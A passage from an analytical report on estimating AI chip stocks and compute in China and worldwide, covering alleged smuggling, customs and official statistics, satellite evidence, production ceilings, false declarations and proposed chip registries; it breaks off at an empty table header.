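The Megaspeed allegation rests on the same subtraction that nuclear inspectors use. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. Nvidia catalogued equipment at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips:

136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for

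Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, which turns 50,000 chips into about 111,000 H100e.

The unaccounted-for chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue, and some could have gone to legitimate buyers. If Megaspeed's imports grew 2.5 times a year, like the world's, and each chip took six months to install, then 63% of the 136,000 chips, or about 86,000, would have been installed. An ordinary installation delay could therefore explain the whole gap, though no public evidence shows that Megaspeed's deliveries followed this pattern.

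Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion, according to MEXC. Outlook India reports that Singapore's investigation is still open.

The diversion estimate in the reconstruction above depends heavily on where the missing chips went, which is unresolved. It is about 430,000 H100e if none of them went to China and about 780,000 if all did.

The figures also allow a limited check on The Information's later claim linking Megaspeed to the network said to have moved 240,000 older chips. Thairath Online reports that more than half of Megaspeed's imports were newer Blackwell chips. If the customs count is complete, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, so other companies would have had to supply at least 172,000.

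### Records that would narrow the range

A record of individual chips by serial number would help most. Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would require owners to notify the US government when more than 100 controlled chips change location or ownership abroad within three months. Owners would report the chips' serial numbers, their new owner and location, and whether any were lost. Grunewald and Fist also propose software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

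With such a register, inspectors could measure the missing share directly. Suppose the register contained 4 million chips and inspectors asked to see 1,000 chosen at random. If the owners could produce only 900 of them, the estimate would be 400,000 missing chips, with a 90% interval of about 340,000 to 460,000. The top of that interval would be only 1.4 times the bottom, though not all of the missing chips would be in China.

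Serial numbers would also make the overlap between the two sides of Epoch AI's model useful. Biologists estimate fish populations by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for chips:

total smuggled = chips on the diversion list × chips seen in China ÷ chips found on both

If investigators had serial numbers for 150,000 diverted chips, and 500 of 2,000 diverted chips later seen in China were on that list, the estimated detection rate would be 25% and the estimated total would be 600,000 diverted chips. This works only if chips on the list are no more likely than other diverted chips to be seen later. If investigators had followed the same large seller to find both groups, there would be too many matches and the estimated total would be too low.

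Some useful records exist inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that tax invoices show that one company sold about 300 of these servers to a subsidiary for $92 million. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. The invoices do not show where the servers came from or exactly which chips were inside. A larger set of invoices could still replace the guess about volume per seller, if analysts avoided counting a server again each time it was resold.

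## China's total, and checks that do not rely on sales

China has bought AI chips legally, smuggled them, made its own and rented them abroad, so an estimate of its total needs nearly every part of the calculation. ChinaTalk added up the four sources in April 2026:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
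| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Subtotal: chips located in China | 1.82 million | – |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the total because the sellers are public companies. Nvidia's H20 made up about three-quarters of the roughly 2 million imported chips but slightly less than half of their computing capacity. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China, and the next largest maker, Alibaba's T-Head, accounts for about 70,000. Figures for several smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the total doesn't correspond to a single date, but most of it is as of the end of that year.

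Chinese users have access to 2.8 million H100e, but only about 1.8 million are in China, because the rest are rented in other countries. These figures are 14% and 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have failed. Under the Weibull curve with an average life of five years, and with a guessed purchase date for each type of chip, failures would have removed about 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025, or 6% of the chips in the country. More than half of the loss would be among the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before October 2023, and about a quarter of those chips would have failed.

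ChinaTalk seems to have added the low ends of the four estimates to get 1.75 million and the high ends to get 4.8 million, as in its two-year range for smuggling. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. That range still relies on the interval for each source, and the interval for remote access now looks too high.

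### The remote part, revised

ChinaTalk previously estimated remote access from reports and tender documents about particular data centres, with a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. In November 2026, its article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the estimated share of Chinese compute that is accessed remotely from more than a third to about a fifth. The article compares all the rented compute to 1.12 million H200s. It also counts about 0.7 million H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese.

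Subtracting those additions leaves roughly 0.4 million H100e at the start of the year, less than half the April median and below the bottom of its interval. The starting figure could be higher if the new sites also serve other customers or if some older leases ended. With 0.4 million rented, ChinaTalk's April total would have been about 2.2 million instead of 2.8 million.

The new model's overall total is much larger, at about 5.5 to 6 million H100e if 1.1 to 1.2 million is a fifth of China's compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites a lower IFP estimate of 4.6 million, including about 1 million used remotely. These figures imply that chips located in China came to 3.6 to 4.8 million H100e in late 2026. Growth of 2.5 times a year could explain most of the rise, since it would raise 1.8 million to about 3.9 million in ten months.

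Remote access may also become easier to measure. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required suppliers to get a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, licence applications and customer checks could replace the multiplier for undiscovered sites. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems.

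### What customs records can measure

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, estimates from customs data that the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has about 10%. If China's share was already 10% at the end of 2025, China had about 2.0 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's estimate would also be 2.0 million if it used Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling.

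Customs records are a useful check on imports, but they are a weak check on China's total because finished chips that never leave the country don't appear in them. Domestic makers supply about half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count of chips located in China. Both estimates need production figures for that half, and Huawei doesn't publish usable ones.

The same shares leave 18% of world compute for all other countries, or about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. That amount includes whatever Chinese companies were renting in Southeast Asia, along with everything that European, Japanese and Gulf companies were running at home.

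Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese import records, because a buyer may still declare the servers at a Chinese port even though exporting them broke American law. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* relies on this when it compares China's recorded imports with Malaysia's recorded exports.

To turn trade data into capacity, an estimator needs three adjustments:

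capacity added = (imports − re-exports) × share of the value that is AI hardware ÷ value per H100e

The share is hard to find because most international trade data use six-digit product codes. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that these codes group AI goods with others without showing the smaller categories that would separate them. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips, and that code covered $304 billion of imports in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in nearly the same period was $47.5 billion, less than a sixth as much. A 5% change in trade under this code would therefore equal about a third of that revenue.

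American trade data are better because they use ten-digit codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to pick out the codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. Imports of these goods grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%, which suggests that the classification does separate AI-related goods from others. But these goods include much more than chips, so the import figures cannot simply replace a chip count.

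Re-exports inflate the totals. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that goes through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. An estimator who adds the two territories' imports would also count the chip twice.

Counting only the mainland avoids this but can miss a large stock just outside it. The American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. ChinaTalk's April count leaves out these orders. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips equal a third of ChinaTalk's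 estimate for compute located in China. A count that includes Hong Kong would add all of them, even though none was running.

Server assembly causes another double count. Suppose 10,000 chips worth $300 million travel from Taiwan to the United States, go to Mexico for assembly and return inside servers worth $400 million. American customs record $700 million of imports, which at $30,000 per chip implies about 23,000 chips. Subtracting the $300 million export to Mexico leaves $400 million, but the estimator must then divide by the server value per chip, $40,000, to get 10,000. This route matters because, according to Waugh, Mexico is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI-related goods.

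Imports recorded under the chip codes also exclude chips that arrive inside finished products. AEI estimates that the United States must import around 15% of the world's chip production to account for what it uses, but the country reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world's chip imports.

The last adjustment is especially important for China. At the prices in Epoch AI's model, $1 billion buys about 12,000 H100e as H20s but 68,000 as B200s. Even if customs forms record a server's value accurately, its capacity could still be uncertain by a factor of more than five.

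### Counting the work instead of the chips

A second ChinaTalk estimate ignores supply and asks how much compute China's AI services and laboratories need. ChinaTalk calculates it in five steps:

1. Serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems and other users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, so the services need 431,000 H100e installed.
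3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, and the laboratories need about 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use at a given moment, so the fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million H100e.

The first step involves a lot of guesswork, as the figure of 50,000 H100e for business customers shows. ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's report that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At an assumed 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the minimum use by these organisations would require about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then guesses how much other American companies serve and sets China's demand at 40% of the American total. ChinaTalk is least confident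 about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-related and industrial systems, for which there is little public evidence.

Official data on token use fit poorly with that speed. According to the head of China's National Data Administration, the country was using 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026 (Fujian provincial government, 2026). At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, serving 100 trillion a day would take about 5.2 million H100e, more than twenty times ChinaTalk's figure for all inference. The official count may include many input tokens, which take less compute to process than output tokens, and many tokens that small models handle. Even so, an assumed speed that can be wrong by that much is a poor basis for a national total.

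The last step is more troubling. ChinaTalk defines fleet utilisation as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing something at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e already includes idle chips, because steps 2 and 3 added them. The chips actually working at an average moment would be the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year), or 271,000. Dividing that number by the utilisation rate halves the result:

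| Fleet utilisation | From 558,000 H100e, as published | From 271,000 H100e at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The published calculation could still be right if 20% means the share of purchased chips that operators have installed and need. The other 80% would be in transit, in warehouses, in half-finished data centres or in reserve. With purchases growing 2.5 times a year, an installed share of only 20% would require chips to wait an average of 21 months before going into service. A six-month wait would leave 63% installed and imply a fleet of about 0.9 million.

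Nobody has measured the rate of use for China as a whole, and a single rate may not mean much. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, finds that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned platforms. Busy data centres run by internet companies and underused municipal ones need separate rates, weighted by the number of chips each kind holds.

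ChinaTalk's two researchers compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted an estimate to match the other's. Their agreement on 2.8 million H100e is still weak evidence, because the workload estimate depends on the assumed utilisation rate. It would be 2 million at 28% utilisation and 4.5 million at 12%, and ChinaTalk considers both rates plausible. The workload method could therefore have matched almost any total in the supply estimate's interval, and the exact match depends on choosing 20%, a round number in the middle of the range. The November revision suggests that the supply total was nearer 2.2 million, so the match may have come from two errors of similar size.

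The range widens if the utilisation rate for chips that serve users also varies. ChinaTalk allows 40% to 70% for this rate. Combined with a utilisation rate of 10% to 30% for the fleet, this gives 1.6 to 7.2 million H100e, not counting uncertainty about the workloads.

### The official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, in exaflops. One exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the precision decides what the total means:

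1,590 exaflops at 16 bits ≈ 1.6 million H100s

1,590 exaflops at 8 bits ≈ 0.8 million H100s

A government speech gave China's total at the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops but did not make clear at which precision. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) quotes the National Data Administration's annual report of June 2026, which gives the same total as 1.59 million petaflops at 16 bits. Most AI chips have about the same speed relative to an H100 at either precision, so this is also about 1.6 million H100e.

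That is 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips located in China. An official count of working data centres should be somewhat lower than a count of chips delivered. If chips start running three months after delivery and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 1.45 million of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e would have been running. Owners of smuggled chips might also leave them out of their reports. Without any smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be about 1.4 million. If the officials counted the same things as ChinaTalk, their total makes a stock of 5 million H100e in China at that date seem unlikely.

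The history of the series raises doubts about that, because the total changed little between the first quarter of 2025 and late August, then doubled by the end of December. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives 748 exaflops for the first quarter. Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of June as 788 exaflops. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that the head of the data administration put the total at 780 exaflops in late August.

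Growth then slowed again. The ministry reported 1,882 exaflops for the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and Xinhua (2026) gives 2,185 for the end of June. The total grew by 5% in the second quarter of 2025, by an average of 42% a quarter over the next two quarters, by 18% in the first quarter of 2026, and by 16% in the second.

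A switch between agencies does not explain the jump, because the ministry and the data administration gave similar figures both before and after it. A change of precision is also unlikely to explain it. Xinhua reports growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which matches a rise from 788 to 2,185, so officials seem to treat the two figures as comparable.

New chips are unlikely to account for all of the official increase in the second half of 2025 either, which was about 800,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's sales and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling add up to about 840,000 H100e for the whole year, and chips usually take months to install. Data centres may have switched on a backlog of chips, or statisticians may have started to count centres they had missed. In the second case, the close match with the supply estimate is partly luck.

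The official total was also 53% higher than an industry forecast. Gu reported in February 2025 that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected 1,037 exaflops for that year. Forecasts of AI hardware are often too low, but this one started from 725 exaflops for 2024, which fits the official series before the jump.

Some Chinese targets are set at a different numerical precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national goal of 300 exaflops for 2025 at 32-bit precision. That goal cannot be compared directly with the 16-bit figure of 1,590 exaflops, which is about five times as large, because AI chips are much slower at 32 bits than at 16.

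Provincial figures allow a rough test. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou, a southwestern province with many data centres, had more than 150 exaflops in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 total, and that over 90% of it was AI compute. The province thus added about 100 exaflops, or some 100,000 H100e at 16 bits. Investment in its computing facilities that year was about $3.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Huawei's Horinger data centre at about $79,000 per H100e, including the chips. At that rate, Guizhou's investment would pay for only about 40,000 H100e.

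The gap could have causes other than exaggeration by Guizhou. Tenants may bring servers that the investment figure leaves out, or the province may report 8-bit speeds, which would halve the H100e it added. But if other provinces report in the same way, the national total could be too high by a similar factor. Outsiders could check this only if each province published the types and numbers of its chips.

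### Horinger from above

Satellite images offer evidence that does not depend on Chinese statistics. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that inferred the power of the equipment inside.

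The campus has three zones. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern one because its buildings have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports rough cross-checks of 304 megawatts from the electrical substation and 230 megawatts from the backup generators.

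The images also helped to show which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured traces in some satellite pictures, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the resulting timeline:

| Date | Buildings running | Power of computing equipment | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
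| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |

The last row is 76% of the 286 megawatts because 76% of the racks across the Horinger area are reportedly in use. If Huawei had filled all its racks, the three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. That is still within the 90% interval for those buildings, 36,000 to 141,000.

To convert the power into H100e, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The assumption is reasonable for a site that Huawei owns, but the estimate depends heavily on it, because the same 170 megawatts would provide about 206,000 H100e if it powered Nvidia's GB200s.

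The assumption also limits how well the site can be used to check Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them. That share is plausible, but the estimate for the site takes its chip mix from the same sales data, and the site would look just as plausible if true sales were half or twice as high. To test the sales figure properly, researchers would need to find enough Huawei sites for their combined chip count to approach or exceed it.

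Cottier and Bye looked broadly for large AI data centres in China and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 240,000 H100e, or 11% of the official total for June 2026. If the official total is roughly right, most of the country's compute is in smaller sites, so finding it would take a long search.

Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Dense cooling equipment can identify a building full of AI servers, but a few AI racks in a general data centre add little to the cooling equipment already on its roof. A thousand smuggled H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power needed by the equipment now running at Horinger.

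## Hidden production, false declarations and shared errors

An estimate based on sales misses chips that were never sold. If a state or company makes 200,000 H100e for its own use, the estimates of the world total and the remainder are both 200,000 H100e too low, and correcting prices or lifespans would not reveal the error. The supply of silicon, memory and packaging still limits how many chips the maker can produce.

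### A ceiling from inputs

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins them, and some of the finished chips do not work. The scarcer input sets the limit:

chips made ≤ packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging capacity is a third limit, and probably the one that constrains Huawei least, because Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging.

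An estimate of China's AI chip production has to include stockpiled foreign parts, because one based only on the output of Chinese factories would miss the chips made from them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that China acquired 13 million foreign memory stacks, most of them shortly before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei's 910C needs two dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. Before packaging losses, the dies would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million.

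A stockpile also lets a maker exceed what its suppliers can deliver in a given year, so the analyst has to work out how much is left. Epoch AI does this for Huawei's memory at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It had already made about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. These contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. At a packaging yield of 80%, making them used up 7.6 million.
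4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

Like the remainder, this result is weak because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, it could have made 540,000 more 910Cs, nearly twice as many.

### Three ceilings for Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the top of Huawei's interval and the bottom of Nvidia's. The last column below is calculated from each chip's rated speed.

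| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Patel and colleagues thought that China's leading-edge factories could make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs, or about 4 million H100e. For the same year, they expected Chinese memory makers to supply only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or at most about 240,000 H100e. The two figures are compatible because the first is an upper limit set by die production and the second is one set by memory supply.

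The die ceiling looks achievable on their assumptions. Five million 910Cs need 10 million working dies, and a standard wafer fits about 80. If 40% of the dies worked (an invented yield), the factories would need about 26,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. But their claim that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies a month is too optimistic, because at 80 per wafer the limit would be 1.6 million even if every die worked.

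Epoch AI's estimate is well above the memory ceiling for two reasons. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks enough remained for hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei also appears to have designed the 950PR around slower memory that Chinese factories could already make in quantity. The chip is meant for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models.

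If Epoch AI is right, the memory ceiling therefore failed within a year of publication, because Huawei could replace scarce memory with slower memory. The die ceiling is a safer upper bound, even though it is about 4.5 times Epoch AI's estimate, because a chipmaker can't do without logic dies.

Ceilings also rise as factories expand. Chinese memory makers are expected to supply enough HBM for Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 million H100e a year.

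### How much an unknown maker could produce

By the same figures, an unidentified Chinese maker could produce at most about 250,000 H100e of chips that use HBM. The 20% of the foreign stockpile that Epoch AI does not assign to Huawei is 2.6 million stacks, enough for about 260,000 chips like the 910C, or 210,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assigns a quarter of the 2026 output of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to chip designers other than Huawei. That would support roughly 70,000 chips like the 950DT, or 36,000 H100e.

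Much of this memory has probably gone to companies that analysts already count. Cambricon's data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If they used the same 16-gigabyte stacks, Cambricon's 2025 sales alone would have used up at least a fifth of the 2.6 million. A hidden maker that used smuggled or slower memory could exceed the limit, but it would need many dies from factories that other customers also want to use.

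Outside China there are fewer suppliers to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC dominates the packaging of leading AI chips and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They judge that a factory producing frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to run covertly today. A factory for weaker chips would be easier to hide.

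### False declarations

False declarations can make the remainder too small even when the sales figures are correct. The table starts from the rounded figures for the end of 2025 and adds hypothetical false declarations. All amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Case | Estimated total | Declared by known owners | Remainder | True amount outside the known owners' declared stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
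| All declarations are correct | 20.0 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| An owner hides 0.5 and reports it as scrapped | 19.5 | 16.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| The same report, but the estimator leaves the total alone | 20.0 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| A host and an owner both declare the same 0.3 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In the second row, the owner has moved half a million H100e to an undeclared site and reported them as scrapped. If the estimator believes the report and subtracts the chips from both the world total and the owner's holdings, the remainder does not change and nothing looks wrong. If the estimator leaves them in the total, as in the third row, they reappear in the remainder. For an upper bound, the estimator should keep chips in the total until there is evidence that they were destroyed. This makes the bound looser, since it also includes chips that owners really have scrapped.

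The double count in the fourth row can happen without dishonesty if an estimator adds the chips a cloud company owns to those a data-centre operator hosts. Asking each company how many chips it owns and how many it hosts for others would fix this.

If the second and fourth cases happened together, the remainder would be calculated as 3.1 million when the true figure is 3.9 million. The missing 0.8 million is only 4% of the world total but about a fifth of the true remainder.

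A government could arrange false declarations on a larger scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security devices built into chips, warns that governments may influence companies to falsify records. It concludes that it would be very difficult to prove that a government has no secret data centres. Records are harder to falsify when they are kept in several countries, because a buyer's false entry would have to match the records of the chip's foreign manufacturer and shipper.

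### The South African precedent

Nuclear inspectors have checked a declared stock against past production. In 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide whether the declaration was complete, although the plant that made the country's highly enriched uranium had already closed.

IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the inspectors calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates:

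uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

The two sides did not match. One likely reason was that the operators had never set up a formal programme to measure the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. The inspectors therefore compared the declared output with records of electricity use, equipment availability and transfers between plants. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production. They also analysed samples of the uranium and found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

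In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later abandoned them. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that inspectors then examined many thousands of operating records from the plant that made highly enriched uranium, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to that plant. This work substantially reduced a discrepancy in the plant's uranium accounts, and the inspectors concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium it could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved.

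The audit in the IAEA's 1993 report found that the weapons uranium had returned to the civilian authority and was under inspection when the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa had declared the material without revealing that it came from bombs. The report therefore does not support the Belfer Center's alternative explanation, that the figures agreed because inspectors added previously unreported uranium from the weapons. A check on quantities can succeed even when inspectors do not know what the material was for, and the same would be true of a count of chips.

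An inspector could draw up a similar balance for a chip factory:

dies on finished wafers = dies in working chips + unused dies + defective or damaged dies

The obvious way to hide production is to overstate defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory makes wafers with room for 10 million dies and declares that 40% of them work when 45% do. It can then hide 500,000 good dies, enough for 250,000 910Cs, or 200,000 H100e, before packaging losses. The difference of five percentage points might look like ordinary variation in yield. But the hidden chips would also need 2 million memory stacks, so inspectors could compare the factory's records with those of the memory makers.

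Finished chips are easier to audit in some ways than material that can stick to pipes, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But electricity records would reveal less about a chip factory, because the same production lines can make both AI chips and phone processors. SMIC makes both for Huawei.

The inspectors also had unusually good access. South Africa opened every site they asked to visit and had kept many records from the 1970s, although the rules required it to keep records for only five years. But it withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of its uranium suppliers, and it had no records of the natural and depleted uranium transferred to the weapons programme. A reconstruction of AI chip production would need comparable access to several companies in several countries, and most of those companies would want to protect their customers too.

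### What a chip registry would add

Several researchers propose keeping a register of chips from the start, so that nobody would have to reconstruct production later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central database that would record each chip's serial number at the factory and then every change of owner or country. Customs officers would check shipments against it and seize undeclared hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes tracking chips until they are destroyed, and argues that this is feasible because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023.

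Of eight proposals for international agreements on AI that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production.

A register would count each serial number once, whether the host or the owner reported it. It could also require proof of destruction before removing a chip.

Chips sold before the register began are harder to account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes obtaining several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and comparing them with the clusters that owners declare. This is the same subtraction used in this reference, but with recorded sales instead of estimated ones. It would greatly reduce the errors that come from estimating prices and customer shares, but a chip resold informally in 2024 might still be impossible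 to trace.

If cumulative sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, after three years these older chips would make up only 6% of all chips ever sold. But a million missing H100e could still train a model.

A register also can't include chips from a factory that does not take part, and it would not show who rents a chip or what they do with it. Data-centre operators could keep a separate record of the programs they run, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could probably falsify a simple one. For example, an operator could make one large training run look like several smaller jobs. It is easier to show that chips are not running. Chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an owner could show that they are idle by stacking them on a table.

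### When estimates share a source

Comparing several estimates can fail to reveal hidden production or false declarations if all the estimates use the same data. For example, Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis's estimates of Huawei for 2025, and its model for 2026 uses SemiAnalysis figures for memory production in China and worldwide. If SemiAnalysis has overestimated how quickly Chinese memory factories are growing, Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output from domestic memory will also be too high.

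ChinaTalk attributes 701,000 H100e to Huawei. Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to 710,000, about 1% more. Huawei publishes no usable volumes, so independent estimates would rarely be this close, and the two probably share sources.

Epoch AI also notes that its figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Half of that figure is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to make. Both figures draw on Huawei's reported plans, so their agreement is weak evidence of what its factories will produce.

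A simple formula shows how much shared sources matter. If n estimates have errors of the same size and each pair has correlation r, then averaging them is as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With four estimates and an invented correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.2. If each estimate has a typical error of 20%, the average has an error of 18%, compared with 10% if the four were independent.

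Koopmanschap and Barten's bound on hidden clusters inherits errors in this way. They start from Epoch AI's figures, in which known owners hold 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, China holds 1.12 million and other owners hold 3.36 million. These numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that researchers could trace much of the remainder, and conclude that the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips.

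That conclusion depends on tracing that nobody has yet published and on Epoch AI's coverage of chip makers. The makers it omits could account for up to 2.2 million H100e, more than twice the proposed bound. Checking the bound against another study based on Epoch AI's data would not correct for this gap, because that study would have the same one.

Company disclosures are a better test when the estimators have not already used them. Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips showed that Epoch AI's first estimate was 1.8 times too high. Anyone who had reused that estimate would have repeated the error, and their agreement with Epoch AI would not have revealed it.

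### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how much the figures for the end of 2025 would change if one assumption were wrong. Before any correction, the world total is 20 million H100e and the remainder is 3.4 million, which serves as the upper bound on what any one unlisted owner holds. The price error changes the total a great deal but mostly cancels out of the bound, while chips from omitted makers could raise the bound by their full amount.

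| What is wrong | Correction to the world total (million H100e) | Correction to a non-reporting actor's upper bound (million H100e) |
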